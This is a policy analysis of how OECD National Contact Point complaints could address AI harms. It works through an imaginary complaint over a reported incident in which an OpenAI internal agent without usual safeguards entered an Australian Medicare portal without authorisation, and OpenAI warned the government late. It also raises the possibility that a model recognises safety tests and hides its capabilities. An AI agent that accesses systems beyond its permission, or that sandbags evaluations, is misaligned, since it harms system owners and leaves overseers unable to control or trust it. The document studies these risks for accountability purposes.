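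Having developers in few countries could also make the system easier to run. A complaint about a clothing company may involve suppliers in a dozen countries and need several competent NCPs. Frontier developers make most of their important safety decisions in a few places, so a handful of well-staffed NCPs in countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada could cover most of the industry outside China.

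An NCP that received several AI complaints could also build up contacts with technical experts, compare different developers' practices and develop a consistent view of what adequate testing involves. One that handled a single AI case every ten years would have to start almost from scratch each time. The US NCP could also ask the government's model reviewers for advice.

An NCP in a developer's home country is close to the company's headquarters, so it can more easily meet the people who set its central policies. If the developer agreed to strengthen its safeguards, users everywhere could benefit, including those in countries without an NCP.

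These are good arguments for a capable US NCP, but they don't show that the United States would create one. The government would be paying for an office that scrutinizes some of its most valuable exporters and suppliers, while many of the people who benefited would live abroad and couldn't vote in US elections. The efficiency gains also come with a serious weakness, because a single government could undermine the system for most of the industry by cutting a few jobs.

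### European subsidiaries

A complaint to a European NCP about a developer's local subsidiary might avoid some of these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic contract with customers in much of Europe through Irish companies, and Google and Meta run large parts of their international business from Dublin. Under the Guidelines, a parent company and its local entities should help one another, according to how they divide their responsibilities.

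The subsidiary could reply that it only sells the model and that engineers in California decide how to test it. But it should carry out due diligence on what it sells, and could ask its parent for the test results. The complaint would be strongest if it concerned something the subsidiary controlled, such as how it screened European customers, and weakest if it concerned the training of the next model. The Irish NCP chose differently in the Facebook and Airbnb cases, so complainants could not be sure which NCP would lead.

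A complaint about Google DeepMind may work better because its researchers in London help develop Google's models. Under the UK National Contact Point's guide, *UK NCP* (2011, last updated in July 2025), the office examines complaints where necessary and publishes its decision. Complainants could therefore ask a British office to look at technical work done partly in Britain.

### What people in non-adhering countries could do

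A European subsidiary may be less useful to a complainant in Nigeria. Facebook's Irish company served most of the world, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's Irish companies mainly serve Europe, so a Nigerian hospital harmed by one of their models would generally have to complain about the American company.

The hospital could file directly with the US NCP. Under the OECD's commentary, NCPs can offer help with translation, flexible deadlines and remote meetings, as far as their time and money allow. The hospital could also ask an NGO in the United States or Europe to represent it, as SOMO represented hundreds of organisations in Myanmar in the Telenor case. An experienced representative could help the hospital meet the evidence test and keep up pressure during a long process.

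Complainants could also file against other companies involved in the harm. If a European software firm had built the model into a product and sold it to the hospital's attackers, the firm's home NCP could examine its due diligence. A complaint about an investor or a cloud provider might also work, but the complainants would need to show a real connection to the harm. Filing with several companies' home NCPs could help when the developer refuses to engage, though the NCPs would have to coordinate closely related complaints.

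People in non-adhering countries use the system. In 2025, NCPs received five complaints about events in Lebanon, four about the Democratic Republic of the Congo and three about Belarus. The numbers are small, and most potential complainants have probably never heard of an NCP.

A Nigerian hospital harmed by a gang using a Chinese model would have the most difficulty bringing a complaint. The OECD states that no NCP is available when neither the company's home country nor the country where the issues arise adheres to the Guidelines. The hospital would have to find a company in an adhering country that had supplied, hosted or financed the model, or a subsidiary there that had played a part in the harm. If the gang had downloaded the weights and run them on its own computers, there might be no such company.

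## How would a complaint about a real AI incident proceed?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A complaint about it would avoid several problems the hospitals in the opening example would face. Australia and the United States both have NCPs, nobody would have to trace the actions of a criminal gang, and OpenAI has admitted what its agent did. The complaint that follows is imaginary, but the incident and the official response are real.

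### What is known about the breach

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November, at a senator's request.

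OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed a warning to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email the next day. News of the breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. It also accepted that it should have notified the government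 promptly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

### Filing the complaint

Services Australia is the most obvious victim, and the rules don't expressly stop a government agency from filing a complaint. But the agency would be asking one part of the Australian government to handle another part's dispute, and the government has stronger ways to pressure OpenAI. A Medicare patient could file instead, but would struggle to show a personal interest if the agent saw no personal records. NCPs also accept far fewer complaints from individuals than from NGOs.

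The best complainant would probably be an established Australian group that works on the privacy of medical data. Suppose such a group files a complaint with the Australian NCP in early January 2027 and makes two claims.

The group first alleges that OpenAI caused the breach by failing to monitor an agent that could reach other organisations' computers. It cites the general due diligence standard and Chapter IX, which covers technology that a company brings into its own use. The group also alleges that OpenAI took too long to warn Australia, citing the chapter on disclosure and the commentary about sharing information with local regulators. It uses the OECD's AI Guidance to explain what these provisions mean for an AI incident. The Australian NCP has promoted the AI Guidance on its website, so it could hardly treat the guidance as irrelevant.

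The claim about monitoring has firmer support in the text of the Guidelines, but the group knows little about how OpenAI was monitoring its agents. The evidence for the late warning is stronger, because the dates are in official documents and the company has apologised, but the Guidelines set no deadline for reporting an incident.

The group could support its complaint with the tabled documents, the apology and OpenAI's public testimony to parliament. It could also point out that OpenAI recorded the breach almost two months after it happened, following a review of old activity. This suggests that nothing alerted staff at the time, or that nobody acted on an alert.

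Other evidence would be harder to get. OpenAI holds the agent's logs, and the Australian government has not released the full report of its own review, apparently for national security reasons. But OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" when it reported the breach. The NCP could ask the agency what it received, though the NCP would have to deal with any confidentiality restrictions before showing the material to the group.

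### Which NCP would lead

Under the general rule, the Australian NCP has the stronger claim to lead the case, because the agent entered an Australian system and Australian officials received the late warning. The US NCP could reply that managers in California decide how OpenAI monitors its agents. The NCP in the company's home country leads most comparable cases, so the Australian NCP might well agree to transfer the complaint to the US NCP.

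The OECD's rules give the final say to the NCP that received the complaint, so the group has a good reason to file only in Australia. Filing in both countries would give the US NCP a share in that decision.

As the supporting office, the US NCP could help arrange meetings with OpenAI's managers. If it took the lead, the group would have little reason to expect a determination, given the office's record, including its long silence on the Facebook complaint.

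If the Australian NCP led instead, OpenAI could reasonably question its impartiality, because it belongs to the government whose portal OpenAI's agent broke into. An outside mediator whom both sides approved would help, although the NCP would still write the final statement.

### The initial assessment

The lead NCP would next apply its six tests. Assuming Australia leads, most of them should be easy to pass.

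| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant's identity and interest | Pass | The group already works on medical privacy |
| Material and substantiated issue | Pass, with some argument | OpenAI has admitted the main facts |
| Company covered by the Guidelines | Pass | OpenAI is based in an adhering country and has customers around the world |
| Link between the company and the issue | Pass | OpenAI was running the agent itself |
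| Applicable law and parallel proceedings | Uncertain | A criminal investigation could get in the way |
| Purposes and effectiveness of the Guidelines | Probably pass | The case could clarify what companies should do about their internal agents |

OpenAI's best objection to the second test would be that the breach hurt nobody, and that the Guidelines concern harm to people, the environment and society, not to a portal for Medicare statistics. The group could answer that due diligence covers potential harm, that an agent able to enter one health system might enter a more sensitive one, and that the assurance about patient records comes from OpenAI's own review. These points should be enough for an initial assessment.

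On the last test, OpenAI could argue that an NCP has nothing left to contribute because the company has apologised and the government is writing new rules. The group would need to name something it still wants, such as outside checks on OpenAI's monitoring.

### Whether other inquiries would stop the case

Several official processes overlap with the complaint, but most of them should not stop it. In September the government ordered a rapid review of whether Australia's laws, reporting rules and information-sharing were adequate for AI incidents, as set out in the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The review did not judge whether OpenAI had done wrong, and the government has already published the review's 18 recommendations.

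A parliamentary committee on AI has also questioned the company. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing on 6 October, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. The group could quote Kwon's public statements, and mediation about future conduct would not obviously prejudice anyone involved in the committee's work. The European Commission is looking at similar incidents, but an Australian NCP would have little reason to wait for the Commission.

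A police investigation would be a much bigger threat to the complaint. In late September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described a law enforcement response as possible. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. If police did investigate, OpenAI's lawyers would probably tell it to say nothing in mediation, and the Australian NCP could close the case, as the Irish NCP did with the case against Airbnb.

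It could better suspend the complaint until the police finished, or accept only the claim about the late warning and leave the break-in to them. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. New offences normally apply only to conduct after they take effect, so this one should not affect a complaint about events in June 2026.

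### What mediation might achieve

At the 2025 rates of acceptance and agreement, the group would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a settlement. Its chances may be better than that, because OpenAI has already conceded a good deal and has said it wants to rebuild Australians' trust.

**Notification times.** Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks AI incidents, reports in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) that OpenAI explained its silence by saying it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. Under an agreement, OpenAI could send a short warning within, say, 72 hours of discovering a breach, which is the limit in New York's new law, and a full account later. The warning would go to a staffed government contact, so the Australian government would have to help with that part of the agreement.

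Australia plans to penalise developers that don't report cyber incidents quickly, so its law may soon make such a promise unnecessary. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review as recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. A negotiated promise could take effect earlier and cover OpenAI's incidents in every country.

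**Outside review.** Faster warnings would solve only part of the problem, because almost eight of the 12 weeks between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. A 72-hour deadline that began on 12 August would still have left Australia uninformed for most of that time. The group should therefore ask for outside specialists to test whether OpenAI would now notice an agent breaking into someone else's system, and to publish a summary. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, and the test could show whether they work. OpenAI has also promised the White House that it will hire an outside auditor, so this request might add little to its costs.

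**Compensation.** The group has a weak case for compensation because it suffered no loss itself and can't claim the cost of Services Australia's investigation and repairs unless the agency authorises it to. OpenAI has offered help without an NCP's involvement. It committed funding for better cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

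An NCP could be most useful in checking whether OpenAI keeps these promises. The agreement could turn the company's public pledges into commitments with deadlines, and the NCP could publish a progress report a year later. The group would have to insist on this during the talks, because neither follow-up nor publication of the terms is automatic.

### If OpenAI declined to take part

OpenAI could refuse mediation without much difficulty. Suppose the Australian NCP accepts the complaint and offers its good offices in June 2027. OpenAI replies in July that it has considered the offer, but has already apologised, given evidence to parliament and begun working with the government directly. That answer would be plausible, and the NCP might struggle to call it bad faith.

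The NCP would then have until about October to publish a final statement recording the refusal. Its own rules would determine whether it investigated further before publishing.

If those rules allowed a determination, the NCP could make one about the late warning without OpenAI's help, because the company has conceded that it should have notified the government sooner. The NCP would have to be more careful about monitoring because it would lack access to OpenAI's systems, but it could say that the company had not shown it was doing enough, much as the Canadian NCP concluded about China Gold.

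OpenAI would pay no penalty, but it might still prefer to take part, since refusing to talk to an Australian privacy group would look bad after a public promise to do better for Australia. The AI safety regulator that the government plans to create could also use a determination as background when dealing with the company.

### How much AI changes during a case

A complaint filed in January 2027 should end by March 2028, about 21 months after the breach, if every office keeps to the 14-month target. The Australian government took only two months from receiving OpenAI's email on 10 September to publishing its accepted recommendations on 10 November. An NCP may take that long just to settle which office leads.

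AI would also have advanced by then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. For the best public models, it was then up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for 14 months, the length would double about 3.9 times, growing roughly 15-fold to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

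METR measures what models can do, so these figures don't mean that the models would be 15 times as dangerous or as likely to break into a government portal. A more capable model may behave better or worse than an older one. Safeguards may also improve over the same period, and the trend could slow or speed up.

They do mean that an agreement about one model would probably be out of date by the time the two sides signed it. When OpenAI promised to restrict the agent that entered the Medicare portal, it might already have stopped using that agent. An outside review of how the company monitors agents that work for a day might reveal little about agents that work for weeks. The group should instead seek commitments that apply to every internal agent with internet access, and ask OpenAI to repeat the review for each major new model.

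Some promises would stay relevant much longer. For example, a duty to warn a government within 72 hours makes as much sense for a powerful model as for a weak one. The two sides could also agree on that duty early and leave the harder questions for later. The time limits are maximums, and Temu settled its case in three months.

Many cases take far longer than the target. If the Medicare complaint took 29 months, the 2025 average, it would end in June 2029, three years after the breach. There would be another eight doublings in those 29 months if the pace held, but few people would trust the trend that far ahead.

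### A complaint about a danger that has not yet caused harm

In another imaginary case, a former employee of an American developer contacts a British NGO. The employee says that testers asked for eight weeks to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that managers gave them one week. The developer has since released the model, and nobody has been hurt.

The Guidelines allow such a complaint, and people have used them to challenge planned projects, such as Vedanta's mine. But the mine had a specific site, and the Dongria Kondh could say exactly what they stood to lose. A biological attack could happen anywhere, so the NGO can't identify a particular community at risk.

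This makes standing, the right to bring the complaint, less certain. The first test requires an NCP to consider the complainant's interest in the matter, but it doesn't limit complaints to victims. An NCP could accept an NGO with a record of work on AI or biological security, but an NCP that wanted to avoid the case could say the NGO had no more interest in it than anyone else. The US NCP would probably make this choice, because the disputed decision took place in the United States.

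Evidence would be a greater obstacle. In the Medicare case OpenAI has admitted the breach, but this developer would probably say that its tests were sufficient. The NGO has the former employee's account, perhaps some internal messages, and whatever the developer has published about the model. That might be enough for the initial assessment. The messages would be harder to use later, because showing them to the developer could reveal who leaked them. The NCP could withhold them, but should then avoid relying on them heavily.

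The developer would also have a legitimate confidentiality concern. Detailed results could show which kinds of biological help the model gives, and neither an NGO nor a small government office is a safe place to keep them. The two sides could agree on a specialist they both trust to read the results in secure conditions and report only a conclusion, much as Heineken and its former workers agreed on a labour-law expert. Before the specialist starts work, the NGO should negotiate an exception to the confidentiality rules so that it can warn the public if the model proves dangerous.

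The NCP would also need technical knowledge that it is unlikely to have. An official can work out from the dates how long OpenAI took to warn Australia, but to decide whether one week of testing was enough, the official would have to know what the tests covered and what they could have missed. The developer might argue that automated tests can now do in a week what used to take people two months. The testers might reply that the model could have recognised the tests and hidden its capabilities. Both arguments are plausible, and experts could disagree in good faith.

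Under the Procedures, NCPs are expected to have access to expertise on everything their work covers. A few governments could provide expertise on AI. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently, and the Australian NCP could ask the institute for advice. But qualified people are scarce. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to the government's plans by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Specialists may also have worked for the developer or a rival, or signed agreements not to share what they know. The OECD's Investment Committee can consult experts about general issues, but its rules don't allow them to become a panel for settling individual cases.

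An NCP without such help could examine how the developer made its decision, including who overruled the testers, what reasons they recorded, and whether one week was consistent with the developer's published safety policy. A careful official can answer these due diligence questions. The NCP might then find that the developer took the decision carelessly, without judging whether the model is safe. The UK NCP similarly criticised Gamma's due diligence without proof that the company had sold anything to Bahrain.

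That finding would come too late to affect the release, much as the findings against Telenor came after it had sold its network. The NGO might still influence how the developer tests its next model, if the developer had not already released it.

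## What would have to change for the model to fit AI safety?

The OECD already helps to run a separate code for AI developers, and several leading developers publish reports on how they follow it. The code is more specific about dangerous models than the Guidelines, which barely cover them, but it lacks the Guidelines' complaint system. Some of the most practical reforms would bring the code and the Guidelines closer together.

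### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* that October. The code sets out 11 voluntary actions for developers, such as having outsiders test their models, keeping model weights secure, sharing information about incidents and publishing the results of red teaming. It lists dangers that the Guidelines never mention, including help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but it sets no thresholds or deadlines.

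The G7 governments also promised tools to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD built one, the Hiroshima reporting framework, and launched it in February 2025. Companies answer questions on seven themes:

- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage those risks and protect information;
- what they publish about their systems;
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents;
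- how they label AI-generated content;
- what safety research they fund;
- how their work benefits society.

The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them, and being on its list is not a certification. Reporting is voluntary, and a company that never reports faces no penalty.

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. It also covers AI agents and is easier for small firms to complete. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026).

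The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by 19 November 2026. Most of the reporting organisations are not frontier developers, and one is a preparatory school in South Korea. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere reported in 2026, and Google, which reported in 2025, appears to have done so again. Amazon and Mistral AI pledged to use version 2.0 but were not among the 35. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported.

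The code has no channel for complaints from the public. Under the code, developers should let outsiders report vulnerabilities, but those reports go to the company itself. The code's closest link to a National Contact Point is its statement that companies' activities should be in line with the OECD Guidelines. A complainant could already cite the code to show what responsible development involves.

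### What the first reports showed

The OECD (2025) found that many organisations in the first round of reporting were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk. Outside researchers were more critical. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 reports and surveyed 110 people, mostly invited through professional networks. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies described their red teaming but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some of the largest developers mainly linked to documents they had already published.

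These assessments are compatible because the OECD summarised what companies said they did, while Bogen and colleagues also considered whether a reader could check those claims. An NCP would need to check companies' claims.

Version 2.0 makes the answers easier to compare. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (1 December 2026), Russo and Choi analyse the first 31 reports under the new version. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those describe specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. This kind of assessment is the most relevant to the Medicare breach, in which the danger came from what the agent could connect to.

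A major remaining gap is that companies still don't have to say which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, as *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer could complete the whole form without naming any danger from its models. The paper also examines the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed, so it can't show what the whole frontier industry discloses.

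Saeri and colleagues suggest that AI reporting could develop as climate reporting did, from scattered voluntary statements to a common format and then to legal duties. They cite research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report them. But emissions are much easier to measure than a model's safety, so compulsory AI reporting might have less effect.

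### How companies have kept their Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, another set of voluntary promises, call for the thresholds that the Hiroshima code lacks. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025.

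The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

By late 2025, months after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 signatories had fully kept the easiest promise, which was to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

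It is harder to tell whether companies have kept the other promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the 12 published frameworks low scores overall, partly because many of their commitments are too vague to check. Companies can also reserve the right to change their commitments, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

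The Seoul commitments have no complaint channel either, but a company's failure to publish a safety framework would be an unusually simple case for an NCP. If Mistral still hasn't published one, someone could ask the French NCP to look into it under the Guidelines' disclosure chapter.

### A complaint channel for the Hiroshima code

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) makes the nearest published proposal. It recommends that the G7 add specific redress mechanisms for AI harms to the code and guarantee a right to remedy for people whom AI has harmed.

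Using NCPs this way appears to be a new idea, but it would not require a new institution. Governments could direct NCPs, in a sentence added to the commentary on Chapter IX, to use the Hiroshima code when assessing developers of advanced AI. The hospitals in the opening example could then cite a text that specifically covers hacking. A complainant could also argue that a developer's published report was misleading.

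The main drawback is that companies might report less. A developer that describes its safeguards in detail gives critics more to check, while Meta and xAI have published no reports to challenge. To avoid rewarding companies for not reporting, NCPs would have to apply the code to every developer within their reach.

The extra paperwork should be manageable for companies that already comply with EU law. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter report that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align at least partly with the EU requirements.

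An NCP would still have to decide what counts as "appropriate measures" or an "unreasonable" risk under the code. Better reports would help it decide. Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose who has audited their claims, when, and what the auditors found. Saeri and colleagues want each safeguard matched to the risk it addresses. With both kinds of information, an official could at least see which dangers a developer had overlooked and which of its claims nobody else had checked.

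### Technical experts whom NCPs could share

An NCP with two or three staff can't judge whether a week of testing was enough. A shared panel of specialists could advise whichever NCP had the case, so the 52 adherents would not each have to recruit their own. No published proposal for such a panel appears to exist. However, the OECD already has a network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and several governments have AI safety institutes that could lend staff.

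NCPs have 93 staff between them, so a panel of six full-time specialists would add only about 6%, although good AI specialists would cost more than most officials. Governments would need to fund the panel jointly, since the United States, which has the most cases, might not want to pay for closer scrutiny of its own companies. The panel would also need secure facilities for dangerous test results.

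An expert panel would have to advise the National Contact Points (NCPs) rather than the Investment Committee, because the Committee's rules don't let its experts settle individual cases. Panel members should declare any ties to the developer or its rivals, though those ties could disqualify many of the best candidates.

If a developer refused to share its results, the specialists would have only public documents to work from. They could still explain what a careful developer would have tested, which would make a refusal more informative.

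### A fast track for urgent risks

Nobody seems to have published a plan for urgent AI complaints to NCPs, but the existing rules allow one. The OECD's time limits are maximums, so a government could give its NCP a faster procedure without waiting for other governments.

Under such a procedure, the NCP might contact the developer within two days, ask for a written answer within two weeks, and, within a month, publish a short statement on whether the company had answered. It would use the fast track only if there was credible evidence that severe harm was happening or that a release expected within weeks could cause it. An ordinary complaint could continue afterwards.

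This would have helped in the imaginary case of the employee who said managers had cut biological testing from eight weeks to one, if the employee had come forward before the release. The developer would have had to explain its decision while there was still time to change it.

A small office that acted within days would be more likely to make mistakes. Complainants would be tempted to call everything urgent, and the office could publicise a false alarm. The NCP's statement should therefore record only whether the developer answered and what it agreed to do, without judging the model.

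Even an NCP that acted quickly could not delay a release. It might help most by passing the evidence to an authority that could intervene, such as the European Commission. The confidentiality rules would need a clear exception to allow this.

### Determinations, and a price for refusing to take part

OECD Watch already wants NCPs to issue determinations wherever applicable so that companies have a stronger reason to negotiate. To keep companies talking freely in mediation, an NCP could assign one person to mediate and another to examine the complaint, and bar the examiner from using anything said in mediation.

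Requiring determinations everywhere could take a long time, because recent revisions of the Guidelines have come 11 or 12 years apart. At that pace, the next would come in about 2034. Individual governments can change their own NCPs' rules much sooner, but determinations in Dublin or London would help only if those offices, and not just the US NCP, led some of the cases.

A determination would also matter more if companies faced consequences for refusing to take part. Canada already treats refusal as a ground for denying trade support, but losing government contracts would hurt frontier developers more. Bogen and colleagues suggest a milder version for the Hiroshima framework, in which governments and large customers would count a meaningful report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding.

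The same approach could work for complaints. A health ministry buying an AI system could ask bidders whether they had refused an NCP's good offices in the past three years, and why. The ministry would not need the US government's permission to ask. The rule should allow for good reasons to refuse, such as a criminal investigation. Otherwise, a company could lose a contract for following its lawyers' advice.

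Procurement rules would have little effect where a government depends on one developer's model. A developer could also attend every meeting without agreeing to anything and still be eligible for contracts.

### Protected channels for employees

Often only employees know that a developer has cut a test short. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

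Some companies have internal channels for reporting safety concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft 75% for its speak-up culture because employees can report concerns about its safety framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. But an internal channel helps little when senior managers made the decision that worries the employee.

NCPs could give employees an outside channel for reports, although no published proposal appears to suggest this. Governments would first have to confirm that an NCP counts as a "competent authority" under the Guidelines' whistleblower provision. The NCP could then receive a report in confidence, check whether it was plausible and help the employee find an NGO willing to file a complaint.

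Withholding an employee's leaked message from the developer would conflict with the rule that each side should see the important evidence against it. An NCP could instead ask the developer for its official test records and check the employee's account against them, without revealing the message. If the developer refused, the NCP might have to drop the claim to protect its source.

The NCP would also need secure systems and trained staff. It could not stop a company from dismissing an employee, so that protection has to come from domestic law, such as California's whistleblower rules. An employee not covered by such a law would still be taking a serious risk.

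### An arrangement open to China

None of these changes would have much effect on Chinese developers. The Hiroshima framework is open to organisations from OECD countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI and countries that adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups. Bogen and colleagues propose opening it to 13 more countries that support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and Nigeria but not China.

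The Seoul commitments show that Chinese companies can join an international code without their government. China did not sign the governments' declaration at that summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), but Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the company commitments. None of the three had published a safety framework by late 2025, nor had several Western companies.

China could also adopt the substance of a standard without joining the OECD. In 2015 a Chinese chamber of commerce for the minerals trade issued due diligence guidelines based on the OECD's, after working with the OECD on them. A Chinese AI industry association could base guidelines on the Hiroshima code in the same way.

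A complaint system would be harder. China could name an office to receive questions from NCPs about Chinese models and send its own about Western ones, though no published proposal includes this idea. Both sides could start with incident warnings, since neither side wants a criminal gang or a runaway agent attacking its hospitals.

Including China would probably require a narrower agreement. China might accept questions about cyberattacks but not about surveillance or censorship, and human rights groups could reasonably object to the omission. Neither side could verify the other's answers, and a Chinese office would be no more independent of its government than the US NCP is of the State Department, and probably less so. The OECD (2024) has suggested more modest links through the United Nations, such as opening its database of AI policies to more UN members. These would spread information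 but would not provide a way to file complaints.

### Two designs that bind more tightly

All the reforms above would leave the code itself voluntary. Governments and companies have gone further in other fields, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who makes the promises | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | AI developers | Companies report on themselves | Bad publicity |
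| Seoul commitments | AI developers | Outside groups such as METR keep lists | Bad publicity |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Governments | Other governments | Critical public reports on governments; prosecution of companies and individuals that pay bribes |
| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing brands | Independent engineers | Arbitration, with awards that courts can enforce |

### The Anti-Bribery Convention

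The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, signed in 1997 and in force since 1999, requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. Each party must also be able to punish companies as well as individuals. Prosecutors may not let national economic interest influence a case. That rule addresses the same conflict of interest that a government would face over its own AI developers.

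Officials from other countries review each government's laws and enforcement, visit the country, and interview prosecutors, companies and NGOs. The OECD publishes their report, and the government under review can't veto it. But when the Investment Committee considers a badly run NCP, the government concerned can block a decision because it takes part in the consensus.

The convention changed the law in dozens of countries, some of which had previously let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities in 2008 to settle bribery cases. Peer pressure has also worked. After Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia in 2006, the OECD's reviewers criticised it repeatedly, and Parliament passed a much stronger bribery law in 2010.

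Enforcement has been patchy, however, and a treaty can't easily make a powerful government enforce the law it requires. Transparency International judged in 2022 that only the United States and Switzerland were actively enforcing the ban. In February 2025 President Trump paused new American investigations, arguing that the US law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed them that June under narrower guidelines.

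Several conditions made the convention possible. The United States had banned foreign bribery in 1977, after a series of corporate scandals, and its companies wanted their competitors to face the same rule. Bribery was also fairly easy to define, and few governments would defend it in public. Most of the large exporters of the time were based in OECD countries.

AI only partly meets these conditions. Some American developers would like their rivals to face the same rules, but the United States has no general AI safety law for other countries to copy. The largest foreign rivals are Chinese, and China has not joined even the Anti-Bribery Convention. It is also unclear what conduct governments would criminalise. Whether a company tested a model enough is a matter of judgment, and a broad offence could punish honest mistakes.

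A narrower treaty might work better. Governments could agree to punish companies that hide a serious AI incident or lie to the authorities about test results, both of which are easier to define than unsafe development. The offence Australia is considering would go further. But a treaty could take decades, as 22 years passed between the American bribery law and the convention's entry into force. Governments could adopt similar peer reviews much sooner and use them to examine how each country supervises its frontier developers.

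### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

The Bangladesh Accord was a contract between brands and unions. Independent engineers inspected the brands' supplier factories and published the results, and each factory had to make repairs by a deadline. The brands had to make sure the factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the arbitrators' decision.

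The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, which eventually fixed around nine in ten of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many missed their deadlines. In 2016 the unions began arbitration against two brands. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to repair factories. Some large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, had rejected the agreement and set up a less binding scheme. In 2020, after pressure from factory owners and the Bangladeshi government, the inspections passed to a new body in which the owners share control. The brands and unions have since signed new binding agreements and extended the model to Pakistan.

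The disaster was essential, since only two companies had signed a similar agreement that unions proposed before the collapse. The brands had enormous influence over factories that depended on their orders, and engineers already knew what a safe building looked like. Because competitors signed together, none of them had to bear the costs alone. The unions also had the money and the legal right to bring a case.

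AI is an easier subject in some respects, because a handful of signatures would cover most frontier developers outside China, and these companies could afford far more inspections than a garment factory can. A joint agreement would also address their fear of losing customers to a rival that tests less, though lawyers would have to make sure that an agreement to delay releases did not break competition law.

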